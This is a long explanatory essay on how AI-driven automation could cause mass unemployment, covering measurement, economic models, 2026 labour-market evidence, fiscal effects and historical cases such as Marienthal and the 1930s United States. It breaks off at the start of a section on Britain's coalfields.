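# Mass unemployment from automation: its effects on crime, family life and social stability, and the policies proposed for it

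## How could automation cause very high unemployment, and is it happening?

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over paid work. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase in 1930 and expected the problem to be temporary. In the waves of mechanisation since then, it mostly has been, as people moved into other work and real wages rose over the long run. Artificial intelligence has revived the worry. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that 62% of French people think AI threatens jobs.

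No country has had a large share of its adults out of paid work for years, so it is uncertain how that would affect crime, marriage, births and the stability of governments, or how much an income that does not depend on a job could help. There is good evidence from smaller shocks, such as factory closures, depressions and regions that lost their main industry, and from trials that gave people cash. But all of it comes from economies in which most adults who wanted work had it, and nobody knows how well it applies to one in which few did.

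### Counting people without work

The unemployment rate is the number of people without a job who are looking for one, as a share of everyone who is working or looking for work. The employment rate is the share of working-age adults who have a job. Neither gives a full picture on its own, and the unemployment rate can be very misleading.

Automation could put many people out of work without a lasting rise in the unemployment rate, because the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults. In an ordinary year 760 have jobs, 40 are looking, and 200 do neither because they are studying, ill or caring for someone. The unemployment rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%, and the employment rate is 76%. If machines take over 360 of the jobs and everyone who lost one keeps looking, 400 out of 800 people are unemployed and the rate is 50%. But some people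 stop looking because they retire early, go on disability benefits or live on a spouse's pay. If only 21 people are still looking after some years, the unemployment rate is 21 out of 421, or 5% again, even though the employment rate has dropped to 40%.

Young Canadians are a milder, real example of how the unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work. Among 15-to-24-year-olds at the end of 2025, Statistics Canada (2026) put the unemployment rate at 13.3% and the employment rate at 54.8%, which implies that about 37% of the age group was neither working nor looking for work. Many of them were students, so this is not a disaster.

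Long-term unemployment means being out of work and looking for a job for a year or more. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and salaries. The rest goes to the owners of capital.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, built its *Economic Policy Framework* around unemployment rates of about 5%, which it treats as the ordinary baseline, and about 10%, which it calls recession-level. The United States reached 10% in 2009. The worst national rates have been far higher, at roughly 25% in the United States in 1933, more than 25% in Greece and Spain in 2013, and about 35% in South Africa at the end of 2021. Nearly two-thirds of the labour force there still had a job. No country on record has come close to near-universal automation, in which machines can do almost every paid task more cheaply than people.

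### Tasks lost, tasks gained and cheaper goods

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, an approach that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. Machines rarely take over every task in a job at once, but when they take over some, employers need fewer people to produce the same output. Some workers are then displaced, meaning they lose their jobs because their employer closes, shrinks or automates, rather than because of anything they did.

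If software halves the labour each invoice needs, a firm with 100 bookkeepers needs only 50 to process the same number of invoices. But each invoice now costs less to process, so the price falls and customers may order more. If orders rise by half, the firm needs 75 bookkeepers. If orders double, it needs all 100, and if they triple, it has to hire. Customers who don't order more still save money, which they spend on other things, creating work in other industries. Lower prices can therefore offset much of the job loss, though the bookkeepers may not get the new jobs.

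Automation also creates new tasks, which help offset the jobs it removes. Someone has to check the software, sell it and deal with the cases it gets wrong, and over decades whole occupations appear that nobody had planned for. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. This is the best historical reason to doubt predictions of permanent joblessness.

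Neither offset is guaranteed, however. Extra demand for invoices helps bookkeepers only while some step in processing an invoice still needs a person, and a new task helps workers only if people do it better or more cheaply than a machine would. Both conditions held for looms, tractors and spreadsheets, but the historical record cannot show whether they would hold for a machine that could do nearly everything.

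### If machines could do almost every task

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give a compact way to see the difference. In their model, production needs physical capital (buildings, computers, robots) and a thinking input, S, which people and AI supply together. One version of the formula is

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

where H is human thinking work, β is the weight on it, and ω measures how easily one replaces the other. If ω is below zero, people and AI need each other. If it lies between zero and one, AI can do the whole job alone.

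Suppose β is one half, H is 1, and AI grows from 1 to 100. With ω at −1, S rises only from 1 to about 2, because human work has become the bottleneck. Without people, S would be zero. An extra unit of human work now adds nearly four times as much to S as it did before, which is good for wages. With ω at 1, S rises from 1 to 50.5, and it would still be 50 without people. An extra unit of human work adds as much to S as before, but thinking is now abundant, so each unit of it is worth much less unless buildings and machines multiply just as fast.

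Whether workers become unemployed then depends on the wages they are willing and legally allowed to accept. If software does an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, employers have no reason to pay a person more for the same work. With a minimum wage of $15, they hire no bookkeepers, and those who keep looking for work are unemployed. With no minimum, some bookkeepers take the $2 and count as employed. Others have savings, a pension or a working spouse, decide that $2 is not worth it, and stop looking for work, so they are not counted as unemployed. Near-universal automation might therefore never produce an unemployment rate of 50% or 80%. Growiec and colleagues also leave open whether unemployment would rise, because some people may be willing to work at any wage, and manual workers might keep their jobs longer than office workers if robots are scarce. They do expect labour's share of income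 to fall steeply.

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger for policy because it is familiar and frequently measured, but advises governments to also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. Judging by the town described above, governments seem to need at least these additional indicators.

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the standard source for the view that AI's economic effects will be modest. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years (a little under 5%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14%), and got a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over the decade. An economy that changes so slowly has time to move people into other work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, considers machines that master ever more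 complex tasks. In their model, if there is no limit to how complex human work can get, and enough of it is very complex, people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse while output grows rapidly. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces the investment that would keep labour scarce.

The two papers disagree much more about what machines will be able to do than about economics. Acemoglu's multiplication works for small changes, so it would no longer apply if 90% replaced his 5%. His 5% also rests on what early chatbots could do, but Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of task AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months. They concede that the economic impact has been disappointing so far beyond a few uses such as coding and telemarketing, which they attribute to slow adoption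 and the cost of reorganising firms. The evidence to date fits Acemoglu's picture but cannot refute theirs, because nobody has yet built the machine they assume.

### The evidence as of late 2026

Mass unemployment has not occurred. The best recent data from the United States, France and Canada show no sign of an economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. They do show a weak job market for young workers, but economists dispute the cause.

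In the most detailed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and split them into five groups. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, total employment in the sample rose about 6%, while employment in the most exposed group rose about 4%.

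The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with a 15% gap a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than laying people off, and base pay did not adjust. Employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, and held up or grew where they use it as an aid.

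Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution, with good reason, that this evidence is descriptive and does not prove cause. Some of the divergence began around the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks once they control for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP sample, which leans towards big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version, argued that the pattern is not an early sign of AI displacement. Since then the gap has kept widening, long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the rival explanation that higher rates caused it. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded. AI probably explains part of it, but the data are not yet sufficient to establish how much.

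The fall in hiring looks similar in France, but total employment looks steadier. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared young people's permanent contracts across occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. That is roughly 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs. Departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively, so headcount barely changed. Firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

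The evidence that AI is to blame is weakest in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, points to falling vacancies in entry-level jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker, and attributes part of the fall to ordinary productivity growth. The Bank of Canada did find a rising risk of unemployment in exposed occupations, mainly because people had difficulty finding jobs rather than because of layoffs.

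Employers' expectations are mixed. Banque de France (2026) reported that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more heavily tend to expect faster employment growth. Genre and Parpais, also at the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that the firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on jobs over three years. Some firms in finance and IT have blamed layoffs on AI, though DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. It concludes that no study can yet determine the total effect, because the period is short and firms' use of AI is still modest.

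### How researchers isolate the effect of losing work

Unemployed people differ from employed people in many ways besides lacking a job, so simply comparing the two groups proves little about the effects of unemployment. Most of the stronger studies on crime, families and politics use one of the following designs.

A mass-layoff study compares workers who lost jobs in large layoffs with similar workers who kept theirs. A firm that dismisses one person may have picked someone who drinks or misses shifts, and those habits also predict arrests and divorces. When a whole plant closes, individual conduct explains very little about who loses a job. Suppose that police arrest 2 in every 100 workers a year in both groups before a closure, and that afterwards they arrest 3 in 100 of the displaced workers and 2.2 in 100 of the others. The increase of 0.2 among the others is an estimate of what would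 have happened without the closure, so the closure added an estimated 0.8 in every 100 displaced workers. This estimate depends on how well the groups match, which researchers check by seeing whether their outcomes moved together in earlier years. These studies also measure job loss in places where other firms are still hiring, and they miss people who were never hired, the group that AI may be affecting now.

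Researchers estimate the effects of industrial robots by comparing areas with different robot exposure. To calculate an area's exposure, they take each industry's share of local jobs in some early year, multiply it by the robots that industry later added per thousand workers, and sum over industries. If carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a town with 40% of its jobs in cars has an exposure of 8 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 5% has an exposure of 1. Researchers use the early industry mix because local purchases of robots might reflect a boom or a labour shortage. They then check whether jobs, marriages or votes changed more in the town with higher exposure. Car towns may have had other troubles, such as foreign competition, and a careful study has to control for them. The comparison also leaves out effects that robots had on the whole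 country, such as cheaper cars.

The eligibility-cutoff comparison looks at people just on either side of an arbitrary line in a rule. If a country pays unemployment benefits only to people who worked at least twelve months, someone with eleven and a half months gets nothing and someone with twelve and a half gets paid, though the two are otherwise much alike. A sharp difference in arrests between the two groups is then good evidence of the payment's effect. The method fails if people can control which side of the line they fall on, so researchers check for an unusually large number of people just above it. Even when the method works, it measures the effect of a temporary payment on people near one threshold, most of whom could expect to find another job. A permanent income for people with no such prospect might have quite different effects.

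## What would mass joblessness do to the economy itself?

Mass joblessness could occur in two very different economies. In a slump, output falls because people cannot afford what firms are able to produce, and factories and workers stand idle. In abundance without wages, machines produce more every year but few people earn any of it by working. The United States in 1933 and Greece and Spain in 2013 were in slumps. No country has experienced abundance without wages, so economists' claims about it come from models.

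People often confuse a slump with an economy that has abundance but no wages, for instance when they predict that AI will make companies enormously rich and also leave them without customers. The two need different remedies. A country in a slump has become poorer, and firms rehire if its government or central bank gets people spending again. A country with abundance but no wages is richer than ever, and extra spending may just buy more output from machines. Its problem is how people who own very little can get a share of what the machines make.

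### The demand externality

When a firm lays people off, they spend less, and most of the spending they cut would have gone to other firms. Economists call this loss a demand externality because it falls on other firms rather than the one that caused it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which this externality leads firms to automate more than is good even for their owners.

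Suppose ten identical firms make up an industry. A worker is paid 100 for each task, and AI could do it for 30, so a firm saves 70 by automating a task. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, so is 70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on this industry's goods, so the industry loses 35 in sales, spread evenly over the ten firms. The firm that automated the task saves 70 and loses 3.5 in sales, while its nine rivals together lose the other 31.5.

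Some tasks are harder to hand to a machine than others, which the model captures with a friction parameter, k. With k at 100, the easiest task costs almost nothing to convert, the task halfway along costs 50 and the hardest costs 100. Each firm keeps automating until the conversion cost has used up its private gain of 66.5, which happens after 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole 35 of lost sales and stop after 35% of tasks. The general formulas for the share of tasks are

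what each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N)/k

what would be jointly best = (s − ℓ)/k

where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the sales the industry loses per task, and N is the number of firms. Competition makes the gap wider. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales itself and automate 35% of tasks, two firms would each automate 52.5%, and with thousands of firms the figure approaches 70%.

The extra automation leaves both firms and workers worse off. If all ten firms stop at automating 35% of their tasks, a firm with 100 tasks earns about 610 more than it did before AI, and workers' total income falls by a quarter. At 66.5%, the firm earns only about 120 more, and workers' income falls by almost half. Yet a firm that held back alone would give up its own savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. Automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so foreseeing the problem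 doesn't prevent it.

The damage depends a lot on what AI costs. If AI cost 30, the firms would still earn slightly more than they did before automating. If it cost 70, they would automate 26.5% of their tasks, and each would earn less than if none had automated.

### Which policies change a firm's decision

Most of the popular policies would not move firms' automation rate from 66.5% towards 35%. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work or income test, raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it does not change the incentive to automate another task. A tax on profits also fails, because the automation rate that gives a firm the most profit before tax also gives it the most after tax. Sharing profits with workers helps a little, because some of the money comes back as sales, but even if the ten firms handed over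 all their profits, automation would drop only to about 64%. Agreements among firms to limit automation would break down, because each firm gains by cheating.

In the model, a tax on each automated task works if it equals the sales that rivals lose, which is 31.5 here. A firm's private gain from automating a task then drops from 66.5 to 35, and it automates only 35% of its tasks. Payments only to displaced workers also help, unlike UBI, because they raise the share of lost pay that workers recover. If that share rose from 30% to 60%, the industry would lose 20 in sales per automated task, and the gap between the share of tasks firms automate and the jointly best share would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 18.

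The UBI result concerns only whether the payment slows automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that a UBI would still support living standards. They also concede that an automation tax in one country could push automation abroad.

### Would spending really collapse?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model has one industry, one period and identical firms. Each firm makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, and the price falls until all the goods sell. The "lost demand" therefore reduces firms' revenue but not their output. Customers pay less for the same goods, but a welfare measure based on money incomes leaves out this benefit. They concede a version of this point for AI that also raises output. The model gives a good reason why competing firms might automate too fast, but it does not by itself produce a slump.

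Their basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their gains in the industry, and critics of such spirals mostly attack this assumption. The economist Gerard MacDonell, quoted by Finviz, was answering a different doom scenario, from the firm Citrini Research, but his objection applies here too. He argued that production generates income, and whoever receives it is likely to spend or invest it. If owners spent half of their 70 in the industry, that would replace the 35 that workers no longer spend, before conversion costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that owners spend a smaller share than workers do. In the example, if owners spent a fifth of their profits in the industry, firms would still automate about 66% of tasks.

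That reply works for one industry but is weaker for a whole economy. When owners spend their money on yachts or data centres, it leaves the industry but becomes sales for other businesses. Demand falls across the economy only if owners save more than others want to borrow and invest.

Economists disagree about whether spending would fall. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), argues that it wouldn't, because rapid progress would bring new things so attractive that people would buy them even with prices falling. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from the venture capital firm a16z, that human wants have no limit, so when goods get cheaper, people will spend the savings on something new. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, takes seriously the worry that spending would fall. If owners of capital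 already have enough of most things, moving income to them from workers who would have spent it can shrink the economy.

Rich households save a larger share of their income, so a shortfall in spending is a real possibility. The argument that people's wants are unlimited is a good reason to think that output could stay high, but a much weaker reason to think that jobs could, because machines might also make the new things people want.

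Whether weak spending turns into a slump depends heavily on policy. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model the same externality in a whole economy. Workers spend everything they earn, the richest tenth own the capital and like to hold wealth, and money wages adjust slowly. In their numerical example, automation raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's capacity by 10%. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by about 7%. Workers' income falls by about 12%, because they get a smaller share of a smaller total. If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Workers are worse off at first but eventually consume more than before.

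Keeping everyone employed would be hard. Automation can lower the real wage at which firms will hire everybody. Employers rarely cut money wages, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank has to tolerate some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may call for interest rates below zero, which central banks have little room to set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which hold down firms' costs and support workers' incomes. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, also find that AI lowers demand for labour in the short run, and that unemployment can follow when money wages cannot fall.

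These models deal with modest automation and give odd results when stretched to near-universal automation. In Fornaro and Wolf's formula, output would fall by 60% if the owners' share rose to 100% and the central bank did nothing in response, but this is not a forecast. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) suggests that demand could shift from human consumption to investment in AI, such as energy, computing and specialised hardware. An economy in which machines mostly build more machines could grow very quickly while most people bought little.

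### Growth without wages

Korinek gives figures for four scenarios from his model with Donghyun Suh, in which wages depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they never can, and automation proceeds steadily, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step. If they can within 20 years, wages grow for a while and then collapse before full automation arrives, while output growth settles at 18% a year, which doubles the economy about every four years. If it takes machines only five years, wages start to collapse in year three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation takes over work such as office jobs, but some tasks always require people. Wages collapse there too, then recover as the economy builds up enough capital to make labour scarce again. Governments would struggle to tell a temporary collapse from a permanent one at the time.

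Some economists argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so there would still be gains from people and machines each doing what they are relatively best at. Korinek accepts this but notes that it does not determine how much people would earn. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, but this did little to protect their economic value. Once wages have collapsed in his scenarios, a worker earns the same as the return on a machine doing the same work, and that return falls as machines multiply.

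Low wages would be less of a problem if everything became cheap too, but Korinek thinks computers and robots may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food, partly because nobody can manufacture land. Someone on a low wage might then get software and entertainment almost free but be unable to pay the rent.

The labour share depends on how far people and machines can replace each other. In the formula from Growiec and colleagues for combining human and AI thinking, suppose again that human work stays at 1 while AI grows from 1 to 100, and that each starts with half of the income that goes to thinking. The human share of that income rises to 99% if people and AI need each other (ω = −1), and falls to 1% if AI can do the whole job alone (ω = 1).

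Growiec and colleagues find the same split for the economy as a whole. If AI can do only some of the essential tasks, workers move into the rest, their work becomes scarce and well paid, and the labour share settles above zero. The labour share falls towards zero if AI can do all of them. The share going to AI software eventually falls towards zero too, because software is easy to copy. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of scarce physical equipment, such as computers and robots.

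In these models, workers do well if 99% of the essential tasks are automated but badly if all of them are. I would be cautious about the first result, because it assumes that displaced people can do the remaining tasks. If the last human jobs were in surgery or elite sport, a few people would earn a great deal and most former bookkeepers would earn nothing from them.

Inequality rises as the labour share falls because capital is distributed far less equally than the ability to work. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If the richest tenth receive 30% of all wages and 75% of all income from capital, they get 48% of national income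 when the labour share is 60% and about 70% when it is 10%, even with no change in who owns the capital. Spreading ownership more widely would weaken this effect, and several proposals for an economy with little paid work rely on that.

### A tax system built on wages

Governments in rich countries raise much of their money from work. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes take about a third of what it costs to employ someone (Wossnig, 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). If an employer pays 100 for a worker, the government gets about 33. Suppose AI then does the job for 30, and the government takes 15% of the 70 the employer gains in profit. The government now gets about 10 from the employer, plus whatever tax the AI supplier pays, and it may owe the former worker benefits. If competition forces the employer to pass the saving on as lower prices, there is less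 profit to tax, although each unit of revenue buys more.

The 15% is a rough estimate of the rate at which the United States would tax the extra capital income from AI, taken from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The rate is low partly because the tax code taxes new investment lightly. The paper considers a future in which AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the gains go to the richest fifth.

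Federal debt is officially projected to rise from 101% to 175% of GDP (a year's national output). If the government taxed those gains at 25.9%, the average rate for that group, debt would end up at about 81% of GDP instead. If the gains all went to owners of capital, who pay about 15%, it would end up at about 126%.

Revenue does not collapse in either version. The economy ends up about a third larger, and the public finances improve even at the lower rate. But this scenario involves far fewer job losses than near-universal automation would, and the calculation includes no new help for people who lose work. Dynan and colleagues also warn that demand could fall short of supply for years because so much income would go to people who save heavily. Their debt figures do not include the cost of such a slump.

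Korinek argues that a small part of the extra output from automation would be enough to compensate workers for their lost wages, provided governments can collect it. Wossnig simulated what happens when they don't. A government that promises a universal income without raising enough tax has to borrow, and once the interest rate on its debt exceeds the economy's growth rate, the debt grows as a share of GDP even if the rest of the budget balances. With interest at 5% and growth at 2%, for example, a debt of 100% of GDP reaches about 103% a year later. Governments that taxed enough stayed solvent in the simulations. Wossnig assumes that the economy always produces at full capacity, so the results apply to an economy with abundant output but no wages. A slump would reduce tax revenue further.

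Another problem for many countries is that they don't own the machines. If a British firm replaces staff with an American AI service, part of the old wage bill leaves the country as a licence fee. In Wossnig's simulations of a country in that position, the fees come to about an eighth of output on cautious assumptions, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the capital stock. A tax on residents' wealth would not reach the fees or the foreign-owned capital. Growiec and colleagues note that measured inequality inside such a country could fall, because the biggest winners live abroad, even though the country as a whole would have less income to share.

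## What happened in places where work disappeared for years?

Economists' models are of little use for understanding how people spend their days when there has been no work for years, so the only evidence is historical. The places below differed in how poor they were, how much help people got, and whether there were jobs a train ride away.

### Marienthal after its factory closed

Marienthal, a village of 1,486 people about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, had grown up around a single textile factory. The factory shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and a demolition crew moved in within days, so the former workers could see the rubble from their windows. Robert McMurry, an American psychologist who wrote about the village in 1933, reported that more than 500,000 of Austria's 6.5 million people were unemployed.

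According to the historian Nathan Marcus, Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village. People were arguing at the time over whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) argues that later readers have largely overlooked these political origins. They matter when judging how far to trust the result, because the researchers moved in socialist circles and still concluded that unemployment made workers passive.

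About ten psychologists, directed by Paul Lazarsfeld, did the fieldwork for Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) between November 1931 and May 1932. One of them, Lotte Danzinger, lived in the village for about six weeks. Nobody on the team was supposed to be there merely to observe, so they gave out some 200 pieces of clothing, ran a free clinic on Saturdays and taught dressmaking, taking notes on what people did and said. Families who wanted clothing had some reason to appear needy, but the clinic let the team check some of what people had told the welfare worker. The team also kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories, and collected time sheets from 80 people, a week of meal records from 40 families and a diary that one family kept for them.

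In Marienthal, Austria, nobody had a job in 367 of the 478 families. *The Marienthal Study*, from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, puts unemployment at about half of the workers, which seems low given that count. Austria paid unemployment relief for 20 to 30 weeks, at no more than 80% of the last wage. Emergency assistance, usually about a fifth lower, followed for another 22 to 52 weeks, and then payments stopped. One family of seven lived on 71.40 schillings a fortnight, roughly $16 a day in today's money. On the day before the fortnightly payment, 19 of 38 schoolchildren had dry bread or nothing for lunch, compared with 2 the day after.

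People could also lose their relief for earning anything. One man lost his because he had made a little money playing the mouth organ, and a woman lost hers because she delivered milk and took some home for her children. Villagers also informed on each other more often. The authorities received 9 anonymous denunciations in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 turned out to be false.

Unemployed people did less with their free time than they had when they worked full days. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had just acquired more books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' more serious newspaper fell by 60% despite a very cheap rate for the unemployed, and the party lost a third of its members. The clubs that held up were mostly ones that saved people money, such as the cycling club, which made insurance cheaper, and the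 cremation society. Unemployment may not explain all of the decline, because the newspaper and membership figures start in 1927, two years before the factory closed, and the study had no comparison village where people still had work. The library figures are better evidence because they start in the year of the closure.

Near the end of the fieldwork, a researcher noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so the team hid behind a window and timed them. Of the 33 men timed, 18 walked at about two miles an hour, while 10 of the 17 women walked at three. In a separate count, 46 of 68 men stopped at least twice along the street, compared with 5 of 32 women. Most men no longer wore a watch. On their time sheets, they struggled to say what they had done and recorded a full hour for five-minute jobs such as waking the children. One man described the end of his morning as "in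 the meantime midday comes around".

The women cooked, cleaned and mended clothes that were falling apart, often until late in the evening, and Jahoda and colleagues called them unpaid rather than unemployed. Several said they would rather be back at the factory, even with the housework still to do at night, because they missed the company as well as the wages.

The researchers sorted families into four types.

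- Unbroken families kept the home in order, still looked for work and made plans.
- Resigned families also kept the home in order and looked after their children, but had given up planning or expecting anything.
- Families in despair ran the household just as well and were deeply depressed. One such man had sent off 130 job applications in his first year without work and received no reply. He now spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating.
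- Apathetic families had let the home and the children go. The village's alcoholics were in this group, and so was some begging and stealing.

Of 100 families whom others had pointed out as the neediest, the researchers classed 16 as unbroken, 48 as resigned, 11 as in despair and 25 as apathetic. For the whole village, they estimated that 23% were unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% in despair or apathetic. Resignation did not mean constant misery. One December evening, the men at the Workmen's Club spent hours telling tall stories.

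Families with higher incomes tended to have better morale. Unbroken families had on average 34 schillings a month for each adult (counting children as fractions of an adult), resigned families 30, families in despair 25 and apathetic families 19. Relief rules determined most of this income, so it is more likely that money affected morale than the other way round. But some families were poor because of how they had lived before, like one whose father got no relief because he had never worked regularly. Jahoda and colleagues predicted from only six months of observation that families would slide from one type to the next as relief ran out and shoes wore through.

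Only about sixty people, 4% of the village, had emigrated since 1930, and 47 of them were under forty. The researchers suspected that the most energetic people had left, which would make those who stayed look more passive than the original population. The children had already learned to ask for less. The presents they wanted for Christmas would have cost 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 for children in nearby villages. When the team offered a pair of new trousers for the best essay on "How I see my future", only fifteen teenagers and young adults entered. The five apprentices among them described specific careers, and the others wrote about socialism or a better world but not about themselves.

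Work came back to Marienthal after about four years. Kurt Sonnenschein reopened the factory in 1934, according to the Archives' *Marienthal During National Socialism*, and German businessmen seized it as Jewish property after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The same municipality has hosted a trial of guaranteed jobs since 2020.

### The United States in the 1930s

The American Depression lasted about three times as long as Marienthal's. The number of jobs outside farming fell by 24% between 1929 and 1933, when one worker in four was unemployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession* (2009). A slow recovery ended in May 1937, when unemployment was still around 14%, and a second recession followed. Employment did not fully recover until the country entered the Second World War.

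The employment rate of men aged 14 and over fell from 77.6% in 1930 to 67.5% in 1940. The rate for women stayed near 22%, partly because clerical work kept growing. Older men who lost their jobs had particular trouble finding new ones, because many firms set a maximum age for new employees, sometimes 45 or lower.

The United States had no national safety net at the start of the Depression. *The Cost of Job Guarantee in the United States* describes a local relief system that gave out goods and small sums of money, and set applicants chores such as raking leaves to test whether they were willing to work. States began to organise more useful jobs in mid-1932, and by early 1933 these employed 1.5 to 2 million people. Federal money followed that July. The largest of the later programmes, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), hired millions to build roads, schools and parks. Even so, in Philadelphia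 in May 1936, only about 40% of households with an unemployed member had someone on the relief rolls, according to the WPA's *Employment and Unemployment in Philadelphia in 1936 and 1937* (1938).

The usual unemployment figures count people in these relief jobs as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby argued in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (1975) that they should count as employed, which lowers the rate by 4 to 7 percentage points for 1934 to 1941. His argument is a good one when the question is daily life, since someone building a school for the WPA had a wage and a place to be each morning, unlike the men of Marienthal. The United States in the late 1930s is therefore a weaker example of mass joblessness than the headline rate suggests.

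Fishback (2016), in *How Successful Was the New Deal?*, reviewed studies comparing places that received different amounts of federal money. Relief and public works spending raised local incomes by about as much as it cost, drew in migrants, and lowered crime and several kinds of mortality. *The Impact of New Deal Spending and Lending During the Great Depression*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, links the migrants' arrival to existing residents working shorter weeks and having more difficulty getting relief. Margo (1991), in *The Microeconomics of Depression Unemployment*, adds that federal relief may have worsened long-term unemployment, presumably because a steady relief job gave people less reason to look for another.

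The historian Richard Jensen estimated that about a tenth of the labour force was more or less permanently out of work from 1934 to 1939. Employers preferred people who had lost their jobs recently. But when the war came, they hired even the long-term unemployed, who had seemed unemployable. After years without work, most could still do a job well enough for employers who badly needed labour.

The Depression reached almost everywhere, so moving was only a partial escape. Feigenbaum, Fishback and Grayson found that nearly every local economy declined and then recovered, though by very different amounts. For *Intergenerational Mobility during the Great Depression*, Feigenbaum linked fathers to their sons in census records. Sons from the hardest-hit cities were less likely to rise above their fathers than sons from less affected cities. The difference was comparable to today's gap in mobility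 between the United States and Sweden. Young men left the worst cities at similar rates whether their fathers were rich or poor, but the sons of richer fathers moved to better places.

*The Effects of the Great Depression on Children's Intergenerational Mobility*, a study of more than 265,000 people born in Ohio and North Carolina, found instead that the Depression had little effect on sons' mobility and reduced daughters'. Both studies could be right, because they cover different places and measure mobility differently, the second by occupation and schooling. Neither shows a generation that the Depression left permanently out of work, and the obvious reason is the war and the long boom after it.

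### Britain's coalfields

Britain had roughly 180,000 coal miners before the strike of 1984–85 and about 10,000 a decade later. There were jobs elsewhere in the country, and the economy grew for much of that decade. National unemployment peaked at about 12% in 1984.

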